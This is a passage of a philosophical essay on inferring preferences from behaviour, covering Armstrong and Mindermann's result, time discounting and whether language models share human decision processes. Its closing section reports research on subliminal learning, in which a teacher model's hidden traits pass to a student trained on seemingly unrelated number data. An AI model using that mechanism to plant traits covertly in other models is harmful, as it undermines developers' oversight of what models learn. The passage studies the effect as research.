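Suppose Helen correctly predicts from her own case that Marek will resign in the spring. His resignation fits a man who wants a new job and acts sensibly, but also one who wants to stay and resigns rashly while his pride is hurt. This is a difficulty for the fourth step of the defence from shared origin, which holds that self-projection can also tell Helen whether he wanted to leave or made a mistake.

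Machine-learning researchers face this difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Economists do something similar when they estimate preferences from people's choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that both fields assume people choose rationally, with some random variation. This can work well for everyday tasks. They describe a model that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. However, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that AI researchers have largely accepted, without considering alternatives, that behaviour reveals values.

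People's errors are often systematic. If someone makes the same mistake every time, a researcher using a method that allows only for random error will conclude that the person wanted the result.

### Dividing behaviour into planner and reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer about an agent without knowing how rational it is. They divide the agent into a reward and a planner. The reward, R, represents what the agent wants by scoring each action in each situation between −1 and 1. The planner, p, turns a reward into behaviour and contains all of the agent's skill, bias and error. The agent's policy, π, is what it would do in every situation. A planner and a reward are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

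Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy. Watching the agent for longer would then add nothing, so any remaining doubt about R does not come from a lack of data.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward is compatible with every policy. They prove it in one line by choosing a planner that produces the policy π whatever the reward is. Marek could then want anything, from a pay rise to a career at sea, because his planner would have made him resign regardless. The two compare the result to David Hume's claim that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without some further assumption.

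Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. One is harmless, because doubling every score in a reward leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. The other disappears if the observer sees a rational agent act in enough different environments. The ambiguity that comes from possible irrationality can remain no matter how many environments the observer sees.

The difficulty of telling preferences from errors also matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about helpers that cannot rule out any reward. Whatever such a helper does, under some possible reward it falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

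### Why simplicity does not pick out the right split

Scientists often prefer the simplest of the hypotheses that fit their data, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this rule does not help here, because three absurd splits, which they call degenerate, are always among the simplest.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about Marek |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the actual behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | He wanted nothing and would have resigned anyway |
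| Always picks the action with the highest score | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He wanted to do exactly what he did |
| Always picks the action with the lowest score | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He wanted to do anything else, and chose the worst option |

They measure how simple something is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. The proof has four steps.

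1. Take the simplest compatible pair, (p, R), and let K be the length of its shortest program.
2. Applying p to R gives the policy, so a program for π needs only one short instruction more.
3. A few further instructions turn π into any of the absurd pairs. For the second pair, they are "score an action 1 if π would choose it and 0 otherwise" and "choose the action with the highest score".
4. Each absurd pair therefore has a program no longer than K + c, where c is the length of the added instructions.

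The size of c depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a sensible pair is a single symbol and every other pair is very long. The result holds for what Armstrong and Mindermann call "reasonable" languages, which can express these basic operations briefly.

Preferring the simpler explanation also doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with the negative of that reward. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), the same policy, and the two planner-reward pairs are about equally complex. If Marek wants to leave and pursues this with ordinary human competence, his behaviour fits equally well with wanting to stay and being incompetent to exactly the same degree.

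This shows only that a sensible pair cannot be much simpler than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that it is more complex. A sensible pair has to specify how much bias affects each decision. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much they will pay for something. The pair would have to specify how strong this effect is in each case, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The absurd pairs need none of this detail, since two of them treat every action as perfect and the third treats every action as the worst possible.

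People also disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In experiments on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Whoever draws up a sensible pair therefore makes choices that the policy alone does not determine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of their case as a conjecture.

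Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not seem to help either. The first absurd pair runs about as fast as the policy itself, and the other two can as well if the planner can read the code that computes the reward.

### Could the sensible split be the simplest?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, accepts that the absurd pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair, but objects that the simplest pair might be the sensible one. Every absurd pair contains Marek's policy, and the shortest way to specify that policy might be to describe his real aims and how he pursues them. If so, the absurd pairs would contain the sensible pair plus a few more instructions, and a search that started with the shortest programs would find the sensible pair first. The sensible pair's complexity would not matter, because Marek's behaviour is complex too.

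Kokotajlo adds that the same argument would count against using simplicity to find the laws of physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and absurd pairs are possible there too. For example, the initial conditions could list everything that will ever happen, and the only law could be that events follow the list. Few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics.

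Armstrong replied that physicists are trying to predict events, which corresponds to learning the policy. With unlimited data and perfect reasoning they could finish that task, whereas someone who knew the whole policy would still have to separate preferences from errors. Armstrong also argued that a sensible pair determines both the behaviour and a long list of biases. A program that yields both must be longer than one that yields the behaviour alone, unless the list is easy to derive from the behaviour, and nobody has found an easy way to do that. Kokotajlo answered that this assumes the point in dispute, because if the sensible pair is the shortest way to produce the behaviour, producing the list of biases adds no length to the program.

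Kokotajlo has identified a real gap. In NIPS's published reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one reviewer had noticed much the same gap in a draft, and called the assumption that the biases are complex, even given the policy, strong and unjustified. The reviewer later found Armstrong and Mindermann's response convincing. The reviewer also pointed out that the constant in the proof could be large, which matters because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's probability, so a pair that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less probable.

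The reversed pair is harder to dismiss, because simplicity gives little reason to prefer the sensible pair to it, even if the sensible pair is among the simplest. A programmer can replace "choose the highest score" with "choose the lowest" and reverse the sign of every score, and the program will be about as long as before. Kokotajlo compares the reversed pair to a good theory with a pointless twist added, which a preference for simplicity would rule out, but a reversed pair need not contain anything extra.

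Kokotajlo also doubts that simplicity is enough, for a different reason. A mature theory of the mind might divide behaviour into many components, and people would then have to argue about which to respect and which to correct. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats rationality as a norm that people learn from those around them, and argues that Occam's razor favours this account over theories based on reward. If that is right, the simplest account of Marek's behaviour may not contain a reward.

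Armstrong also explained that the sensible split seems obvious to people because they have a human theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and mistakes to others. They cannot easily switch this ability off, so the split will always look simple to them. It is complex for anyone without a human theory of mind, and very hard to write down as a program.

### Ten dollars today or fifteen next week

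Suppose Marek would rather have $10 today than $15 next week, but would rather have $15 in five weeks than $10 in four. Economists have traditionally assumed that people discount future rewards by a constant factor, δ, for each week of delay. Marek's first choice requires 10 > 15δ, so δ is less than 2/3, but the second requires 15δ⁵ > 10δ⁴, so δ is more than 2/3. No constant factor fits both choices. Crawford (2012) makes the same point in *Behavioural Economics*, explaining that someone who discounts at a constant rate and prefers 10 units of satisfaction now to 15 next week must also prefer 10 in 25 weeks to 15 in 26.

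Both choices make sense if Marek multiplies every delayed reward by 0.6, however long the delay.

| Choice | Value to Marek of $10 | Value to Marek of $15 | He takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 today or $15 next week | 10 | 9 | $10 |
| $10 in four weeks or $15 in five | 6 | 9 | $15 |

This is a simple case of the model that Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, describe as the most common in behavioural economics:

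U = u₀ + βδu₁ + βδ²u₂ + βδ³u₃ + …

Here u₀ is a person's satisfaction now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are later satisfactions. Marek's β is 0.6 and his δ is 1.

At least three accounts of Marek fit these figures. He may care more about immediate rewards, in which case his reward function includes impatience and his planner works perfectly. Or he may care equally about money whenever it comes, but his planner undervalues anything delayed. He might also believe that anyone who promises to pay him later has a 40 per cent chance of not paying, so that a promise of $15 is worth $9 to him. Ericson and Laibson list this kind of risk as a possible explanation. They write "present-focused preferences" instead of the usual "present bias", because "bias" implies that the behaviour is a mistake.

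An experimenter could test the third account by putting the money in a safe and giving Marek the key. No such test can distinguish the first two accounts, because they predict the same choice in every situation.

A standard of rationality might separate preferences from errors, but philosophers disagree about which standard is right. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, traces the usual one to a 1955 article by the economist Robert Strotz. Strotz showed that only people who discount at a constant rate never reverse a preference merely because time has passed. Such reversals can leave a person open to exploitation. Marek's two choices are inconsistent by this standard, but it doesn't show which one is the mistake. A constant discounter would take the $10 both times if δ were below 2/3, and the $15 both times if it were above. Callender argues that discounting at a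 changing rate is often rational, so Marek may not have made a mistake. Greene, in *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, defends the view that rational people do not discount for time at all, which would make taking the $10 today an error.

An observer who decides that Marek's impatience is an error may not be able to tell from his behaviour what he would choose without it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone who can join a gym at a cost of 1, then exercise at a cost of 16, then enjoy a benefit of 30. This person divides any reward t steps away by 1 + t. Beforehand, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.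 Three people with this same reward can therefore act differently. A resolute person keeps to the plan and exercises, a naive one joins and then goes home, and a sophisticated one foresees this change and never joins.

Skalse and Abate also prove that, in nearly all the environments they study, for any reward there is another that produces exactly the same behaviour under the agent's own way of discounting but different behaviour under a second way. This requires the two ways of discounting to treat the first step of delay differently. So even unlimited data on Marek's choices may not show how he would choose if he were patient.

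Other work confirms that what an observer can infer depends heavily on the errors it assumes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning what to do. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average losses from poor choices shrink towards zero, it can infer the agent's favourite action in each situation but nothing general about how the agent ranks the rest. With a more specific assumption about how the agent errs, the observer can estimate the whole reward. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports recovering the values behind a choice in fine detail from the choice itself, but it uses a model of how people turn values into choices, which Armstrong and Mindermann leave open.

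Asking Marek what he wants would help, but it also requires assumptions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that there are infinitely many comparisons to ask about, so the questioner needs some theory of value to choose among them. Armstrong has considered treating regret as a sign of what someone really wanted. But next week Marek would probably say he wishes he had waited for the $15, whether his impatience was a real preference or an error, because by then the wait would be over and $15 in hand is better than $10 already spent.

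### What self-projection adds

Suppose Helen discounts exactly as Marek does. When she imagines facing his two choices, she takes the $10 and then the $15, so she predicts him correctly both times. A reliabilist can count both predictions as justified. But imagining what she would choose doesn't show her whether her impatience is something she values or a lapse. She has to decide which it is in her own case before she can say what Marek wants.

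Another colleague, Ines, also discounts by 0.6. Helen regards her own impatience as a weakness, while Ines thinks enjoying things promptly is part of living well. They make the same correct predictions about Marek but disagree about what he wants. Correctly predicting more of his choices will not settle their disagreement.

Someone could still argue that Helen avoids this problem because, unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who knows only behaviour, she knows some of her aims and errors through introspection. She may remember resolving to wait, being tempted by the ready cash, and realising that she was giving in. Because she and Marek have a common origin, her memories are also some evidence about him.

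Armstrong and Mindermann give an example that supports this argument. Alice is playing poker with Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want his money and think she has the better cards. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that his cards are better. The two rewards are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call. Her decision depends on the cards in the first case and on Bob's manner in the second, so someone who could see how she reached it might be able to tell which reward she had.

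Helen cannot see how Marek reaches his decisions, but Sober's argument from common ancestry applies to mechanisms as well as behaviour. If she does not work by seeking the opposite of what she wants, it would be surprising if a close relative who behaves just as she does worked that way. This gives her a reason, independent of simplicity, to reject the reversed reading of Marek. Armstrong and Mindermann's result makes it puzzling that people often agree about one another's wants and mistakes, and shared origin could also explain this agreement. The two researchers conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that were not learned from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because the assumptions concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

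The opposing view is that self-projection only moves the problem from Marek to Helen. She can notice that she felt torn, but both sides of the conflict were hers. When she calls one side her aim and the other a lapse, she is making a normative assumption about herself. Ines might have felt the same conflict and decided that the urge to wait was the lapse, a leftover from an anxious childhood. People's reports of their own values are also unstable, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that these reports can change with the order of the questions.

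Even a complete view of the mechanism might not be enough to identify an agent's preferences. In a talk about the result, Armstrong described a diagram of an agent in which knowledge and preferences combine to produce an action. If someone erased the labels, a reader could swap the two and the diagram would fit just as well. Similarly, an observer who reads Alice's thoughts as if they were a program has to assume that its parts mean what they appear to mean.

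Evolutionary history does not separate preferences from errors either, since evolution shaped both Helen's ability to plan ahead and her liking for immediate rewards. Some researchers have suggested that many apparent biases were sensible uses of limited thinking in the environments where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this view assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they think is certainly false.

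### Errors that both people share

If Marek were patient and Helen were not, she would sometimes predict him wrongly, which might make her ask which of them was mistaken. When both are impatient, her predictions succeed and give her no reason to ask. The more alike they are, the better she predicts him and the fewer chances she has to notice an error they share. If she takes her own impatience for granted, she will treat his as a preference. Asking other people may not help much, because if they have the same origin they may have the same blind spot.

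An experiment on time preferences complicates both positions. Fedyk (2025), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, gave participants an online task that required real effort and estimated their β, the factor that shrinks all delayed rewards, at 0.82. A β of 1 means no extra weight on the present, and a lower β means more. Participants expected other people's β to be 0.87, which is nearly right, but their own to be 1.03. In an earlier version of the study, Fedyk (2016) found that students were overconfident about how early they would hand in an assignment but significantly more accurate about their classmates.

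This counts against the idea that people know their own lapses from the inside, since participants hardly noticed a tendency in themselves that they expected in others. It also shows that people can recognise a tendency in others even when they share it. If participants had projected their picture of themselves, they would have expected everyone else to be patient. They presumably relied on what they had seen of other people, which is theory-based prediction. However, their success was in predicting behaviour. Someone can know that colleagues put off dull work and still be unsure whether those colleagues are making a mistake or doing what they prefer.

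### Where the missing information comes from

In Armstrong's version of the argument, a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than their behaviour does, so anyone who infers them from behaviour must get the rest from somewhere else. Helen gets it from her own mind, and so from the evolution and upbringing that shaped it. Armstrong argues that nobody could learn the human theory of mind just by observing people, because observation alone would then reveal their preferences. Armstrong's example is a programmer whose clickbait filter removes an article it should have kept. The programmer says the article is obviously not clickbait and fixes the bug, but in doing so adds their own values to the program. This works fairly well because people's values are similar, but the result is not objective.

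The extra assumption may be short even if what it picks out is long. Armstrong imagines a small program that searches an agent's code for a part that scores outcomes and a part that chooses actions by those scores, then returns the first as the agent's reward. The program could be far shorter than the reward it finds, although it would find nothing in a human brain. Helen's assumption that Marek's aims and errors divide in the same way as hers is also short, because her mind supplies the details. Anything without a human mind would need another source for those details. Armstrong hopes that a modest set of starting assumptions would let an AI system draw on psychology research, which already labels many patterns of behaviour as biases.

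But a short assumption can be wrong. "Marek's aims are the opposite of mine, and so are his errors" is nearly as short and fits the same choices. Common ancestry gives Helen good reason to reject it, and to that extent the first position is right. But common ancestry helps her much less in deciding whether impatience is a lapse, because she, Ines, Callender and Greene could agree on every fact about how people discount and still disagree on that question.

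Upbringing may explain why Helen and Marek agree on the answer when they do. If people learn what counts as rational from those around them, as *A Theory of Appropriateness* holds, Helen and Marek may both regard impatience as a weakness because their parents and teachers did. Someone from another community could discount the future exactly as they do and see nothing wrong with it. Helen can learn what someone wants by projecting only if that person resembles her in how they judge their choices as well as in how they make them.

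## What a model inherits from human data

Helen's own mind supplies details about Marek's aims and errors that she could not get by watching him. Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of human writing, which might supply some of the same details even though the model has no human mind to draw on. Suppose Marek's manager describes Marek's situation to a language model, and the model predicts that Marek will probably resign. The defence from shared origin could justify this prediction only if training had made the model's decision process like Marek's.

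### Ancestors and teachers

In 2000, Sober doubted that people could extrapolate from themselves to computers. A computer may play competent chess, or converse well enough to pass for a person, but it does so because people built it to, not because it shares an ancestor with us. Sober concluded that the similar behaviour is "arguably not" a reason to think that the mechanism behind it resembles a human one.

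A language model learns from human writing how people react to a missed promotion. This makes it look more like a student than like the chess programs of the time, which compared enormous numbers of positions using rules that programmers had written. Sober himself counted teaching as a common cause. Even if Marek wrote none of the training text, the language and customs that shaped him also shaped the people who wrote it, and through them the model.

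However, teaching usually passes on what the teacher conveys, not the machinery the student uses to learn it. A child who learns Korean from her parents had a brain like theirs before they taught her. A language model starts as random numbers in a design that engineers chose. It should therefore resemble people in what their writing conveys, such as which reactions to a setback they consider normal. It is much less clear that it will make decisions the way they do. Sober's argument from parsimony gives no reason to expect this, because people and models have such different physical mechanisms.

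### What can pass through text

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) stress that similarity to human text is the only target in pretraining. The model's answers would change if people had written different things about the same world, but not if the world had been different and the writing the same. The decision processes behind the writing can likewise affect the model only by affecting the text.

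Sober's inequality shows what this implies, with the model as Self and people as Other. Suppose people prefer money now either because they distrust promises (M) or because they are impatient (A). For illustration, suppose the training text is full of complaints about broken promises with probability 0.9 if people are distrustful, and 0.3 if they are merely impatient. Suppose also that a model acquires M with probability 0.6 from text full of such complaints, and 0.2 from other text. Then:

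Pr(model has M | people have M) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56

Pr(model has M | people have A) = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32

The model is 1.75 times as likely to have M if people have it as if they don't, so training on text can be a common cause of the kind that Sober requires. But if people would complain equally often with or without M, the model is equally likely to have M in either case. The model's process is then no evidence about theirs, however closely its output matches what they write.

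People also write about why they made their choices, but their explanations can be wrong. The shoppers who preferred the garments on the right denied that position had influenced them, and if they had written about their purchases, they would presumably have mentioned the fabric. A model trained on such accounts would learn people's theory of themselves, which omits the influence of position. It might also learn about that influence from psychologists' reports, but only as a fact about shoppers. That fact would help it predict shoppers from theory, but would not give it a decision process with the same quirk.

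Writing is also a selective record of human life. Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 people who miss a promotion feel humiliated and 400 do not mind. If one in ten of the humiliated people and one in fifty of the others write about it, there will be 60 accounts of humiliation and 8 of indifference. About 88 per cent of the accounts would describe humiliation, although only 60 per cent of the people felt it. A model that matched this text perfectly would overestimate how often people feel humiliated. Someone who goes quiet for a few days, as Marek did, may leave no text at all.

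### How post-training changes the model

Post-training selects for behavior that differs from the average writer's. Developers of a chat assistant typically want it to stay polite when a user insults it and to take over tedious tasks without complaint, and few people do either reliably. If the assistant predicted Marek's behavior from its own, it might predict that he would congratulate his rival and offer to help with the handover.

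In Sober's terms, post-training is a period of rapid change on the model's branch. Path coefficients multiply, so if the correlation is 0.8 between people and the pretrained model and 0.5 between the pretrained and finished models, it is only 0.4 between people and the finished model. The drop in correlation will vary by topic, because developers have strong views about how an assistant should handle insults but probably none about whether it should prefer tea to coffee.

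Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that some post-training rewards humanlike answers, which strengthens imitation, but some rewards correct answers or success at a task. Rewards of the second kind depend on the world and not just on what people wrote, so models that receive them are no longer pure imitators. They think that current models still depend mainly on patterns from pretraining, but that their doubts would not apply to a system trained mostly through direct interaction with the world. Such a system might have real aims of its own and still be a poor guide to Marek, since nothing in that training would make its aims human.

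### Which self would a model project?

When Helen asks what she would do, it is fairly clear whose preferences count. This is less clear for a language model because it can write as different characters, which researchers call personas. A helpful assistant, a cruel tyrant and a bored teenager would make different choices.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) studied how two models represent preferences internally. The researchers offered each model pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and recorded which it chose to complete. They used these choices to calculate a score for each task, then looked for a pattern in the model's internal activity that predicted the scores. The predictions for new tasks correlated with the actual scores at .87 in Gemma-3-27B and .94 in Qwen-3.5-122B.

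They also tested whether the pattern influenced Gemma's choices by adding it to the activity for one task and subtracting it from the activity for the other. Depending on the direction of the change, the chance of choosing the first task ranged from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. Instructions also altered preferences easily. When a prompt described the model as adoring cheese, its choices shifted, and the scores read from its internal activity closely tracked the shift.

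Gilg and colleagues then gave the model other personas. The task scores of an evil persona correlated at −.15 with those of the default assistant, so the two tended slightly towards opposite choices. Yet predictions from the internal pattern correlated with the evil persona's scores at .24. If the pattern recorded only what the assistant prefers, that correlation should also have been slightly negative. Strengthening the pattern also made the other personas more likely to choose a task.

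The personas therefore seem to share some of the machinery that marks an option as preferred, but they prefer different options. The overlap is partial, since a pattern found with one persona predicts that persona's preferences best. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the personas.

This makes it unclear what self-projection would mean for a language model. If the assistant persona considers what it would do in Marek's place, it projects preferences that its developers chose. If the model takes on Marek's character instead, it does something closer to simulation as Gordon describes it. But the model must assemble that character from what people have written about people like Marek. Dennett's question about the imaginary suspension bridge then applies, because the portrayal may be only as good as the information in that writing.

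### Mimicry and gaming

Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that when a system imitates signs of consciousness, those signs are not enough to show that it is conscious. They model the argument on mimicry in biology. Viceroy butterflies, the standard example, evolved to resemble toxic monarchs, and predators avoid both. The monarch's pattern signals its toxicity, but viceroys have the pattern because predators avoid butterflies that look like monarchs. The argument also applies to decision processes.

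| | Butterflies | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Visible trait of the original | A monarch's wing pattern | A person writes "I would resign" |
| What the trait normally indicates | Toxicity | A process that weighed the slight against the salary |
| Similar trait of the mimic | A viceroy's wing pattern | A language model outputs "I would resign" |
| Receiver whose reaction explains the similarity | A predator | A human reader |

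The model outputs the sentence because people write such sentences and developers wanted output that readers would find meaningful. This explanation involves no weighing of slights against salaries, so the sentence alone does not show that the model did any. Schwitzgebel and Pober allow that the hidden trait may still be present. A viceroy might happen to be toxic, and a language model might imitate people successfully by acquiring internal states like theirs, but either claim needs further evidence.

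They contrast this with how children learn words. When a child hears an adult call an object a "blicket" and repeats the word, she does so because she understands that it names the object, so her own understanding explains why she says it, even though her word resembles the adult's. On this view, a model differs from a student in the respect that matters for self-projection.

Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a related difficulty, which they call the gaming problem, in a 2023 essay on the York University news site YFile. A system trained on human data can, without intending to deceive, reproduce the behaviour that people treat as a sign of feeling, and the behaviour then stops being evidence of feeling. One of their examples is a robotic patient, built to train doctors, that makes pained faces. When it registers pressure, it produces a programmed expression modelled on a human one,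 but not for the reason that people make that expression.

Signs of humanlike decision-making have the same weakness. Suppose a language model shows the endowment effect when it answers questions about a mug. In a person, this suggests that giving something up feels like a loss. But the model may have seen hundreds of descriptions of the mug experiments, so it could produce the expected answer without anything that works like loss aversion. Andrews and Birch note that octopuses and crabs cannot game a test this way, because no one has trained them on human data.

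Human data gives people and language models a common cause, which supports the argument from origin. But it also provides a rival explanation for any resemblance between them, since a model could learn from the data to behave like people without having a similar mind. A common history can therefore weaken the inference from similar behaviour to similar minds for a language model, even though it strengthens that inference for Helen and Marek.

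Still, the mimicry argument is weaker against the claim that a model decides as people do than against the claim that it is conscious. A system might behave exactly like a person and, for all anyone could tell, feel nothing. But a system that kept making the choices a person would make in unfamiliar situations would have a decision process similar enough for predicting people, whatever its internal workings. Its practical use depends on how far the resemblance extends beyond situations that people have already described.

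### Could matching people require a similar process?

Imitating a behavior well enough may require acquiring the trait behind it. Schwitzgebel and Pober consider a "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that behaves like a person without thinking like one. They argue that a Blockhead could not evolve, because the obvious way to act reliably as if you had a long-term memory is to have one. They add that a mimic could fool a perfect judge only by acquiring the real trait, but that most judges are far from perfect.

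Pretraining tests a model more strictly than a person who chats with it for a few minutes. It compares the model's predictions with what people wrote next, word by word, over a vast amount of text. The model cannot succeed by storing every possible continuation, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty, while the model has billions or trillions of internal numbers. It has to find regularities in the text, many of which come from people's aims and habits of reasoning. Kokotajlo made a similar point about planners and rewards, suggesting that the shortest description of someone's behaviour might include their real aims. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) allows that the mechanisms behind an AI agent's mimicry might prove functionally equivalent to the neural mechanisms behind human behaviour.

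One weakness of this argument is that a model has to predict millions of writers who disagree with one another. A single human decision process would do this badly, because it would predict that everyone reacts the same way. General knowledge about kinds of people and how they differ would work better, perhaps combined with mechanisms that can adopt many sets of preferences. The findings about personas are consistent with this. Such a model could predict Marek well, but mostly by applying a theory of how people differ.

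The pressure to match human processes also stops where the text gives no information about them. If two processes lead people to write the same things, pretraining favours whichever is easier for the model to learn, which need not be the human one. Any similar machinery that does emerge would be closer to convergence than to homology, because the model learns from human words but develops its own way of producing them, much as bats and insects evolved wings separately.

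Solutions that evolved separately sometimes share important features. Andrews and Birch point out that vision has probably evolved at least 40 times and that lenses have appeared repeatedly, which suggests that lenses matter to seeing well. They propose looking for features of sentience that recur in vertebrates, octopuses and insects. Researchers could compare decision-making in the same way. If separate lineages all evolved the same feature of decision-making, the task itself probably favours that feature, and training a model might produce it too. The evidence would be indirect, because animals had to choose well enough to survive, whereas a pretrained model only has to predict text about choices.

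### Evidence that models converge

Researchers have directly tested whether different neural networks come to represent the world in the same way. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that they do so as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. A representation here is the pattern of internal activity that an input produces. Two models represent things alike if inputs that produce similar patterns in one also do so in the other.

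In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers had measured it. Larger models have wider layers, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated data. They also have more layers, so researchers who compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match are more likely to find a high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their captions, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

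They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with text. It lowered the correlation between one measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability from .86 to .45. The correlation stayed near .85 for a measure of local similarity, which counts how many of each item's ten nearest items are the same in both models. Chance alone would give an overlap of 10/1,023, or about 1 per cent. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which things are close to which, but not on the distances between them.

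Other researchers dispute where the convergence stops. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares the shortest network of links that joins all the items in each model. These links were also more similar among more capable models, so the convergence extends beyond close neighbours, but the distances again matched much less closely. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting for the best match over many layers can remove a trend, and treats overall convergence as an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, warns that some of the agreement may be spurious correlation rather than shared content.

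These comparisons are between models, but the defence requires that models resemble people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies the hypothesis to brains. If brains share the representation that models are approaching, then whatever brings models closer to it, such as greater scale, should also make their activity more like recorded brain activity. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence, including with the human brain, overwhelming, but finds no consensus about what the representations are converging towards.

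Even if models and brains do converge, that gives the defence only limited support. Two people can agree that humiliation is closer to embarrassment than to hunger and still react differently to a missed promotion. Similar representations would help a model form an accurate picture of Marek's situation, the x′ in Helen's prediction f(x′), but would not show that the model's decision process, f, is like his.

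The hypothesis also attributes the convergence to the world that all the models' data describe. If that is right, the models are similar more because they share an environment than because they learned from the same people. A system built by beings on another planet, and trained on their records of the same physical world, should then converge too. That would be a reason to expect minds in general to be similar, whether or not they have a human origin.

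### Traits that pass between related models

Two language models can share an origin much more literally than a model and a person can. Developers often train copies of one pretrained model, called a base model, for different purposes. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that traits can pass between such copies through data that seems unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning.

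*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest, without showing it the instruction about cats. When they then ask the student for its favourite animal, in some cases it names cats much more often than it did before training.

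Cloud and colleagues explained this by the two models' common starting point. A simplified version of the reasoning treats all the changes as small. Let θ be the internal numbers that both models start with, and let d be the change that gives the teacher its preference. The change in the teacher's output is then roughly Jd, where J is a matrix recording how much each output shifts when each internal number changes. Training the student to reduce its squared error in copying those outputs moves its own numbers in the direction JᵀJd. To see whether this agrees with the teacher's change, take the product of the two:

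d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and generally moves partly towards it, even if the examples contain only numbers. A student that starts from different parameters has a different J, so copying the same outputs may change it in an unrelated direction.

Several results fit this explanation. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student in only a few per cent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo models. The same can be true of skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student improved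 at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but a student with a different base model from the teacher's scored 9.5 per cent, almost the same as its control's 9.3 per cent.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, examined which parts of a common origin matter. They used small Pythia models with the same design and training text, but different random starting weights or a different order of the text. For each kind of teacher-student pair, they counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

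| What teacher and student had in common, besides design and text | Students that exceeded every control | Median increase among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting numbers only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the text only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A common starting point is therefore not necessary, but transfer is far stronger with one. The relative effects of shared text and shared starting numbers were different in OLMo models, where the median increase was 3.4 points when only the text was the same and 2.1 when only the starting numbers were.

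The advantage of a common origin also depends on how much information the student gets about the teacher. When Tang and colleagues, in another experiment, trained students on the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next word, preferences passed between different models too, with no consistent advantage for pairs from the same model. Human writing gives a language model much less information, because it contains the words people chose but not the probabilities of the words they might have chosen.

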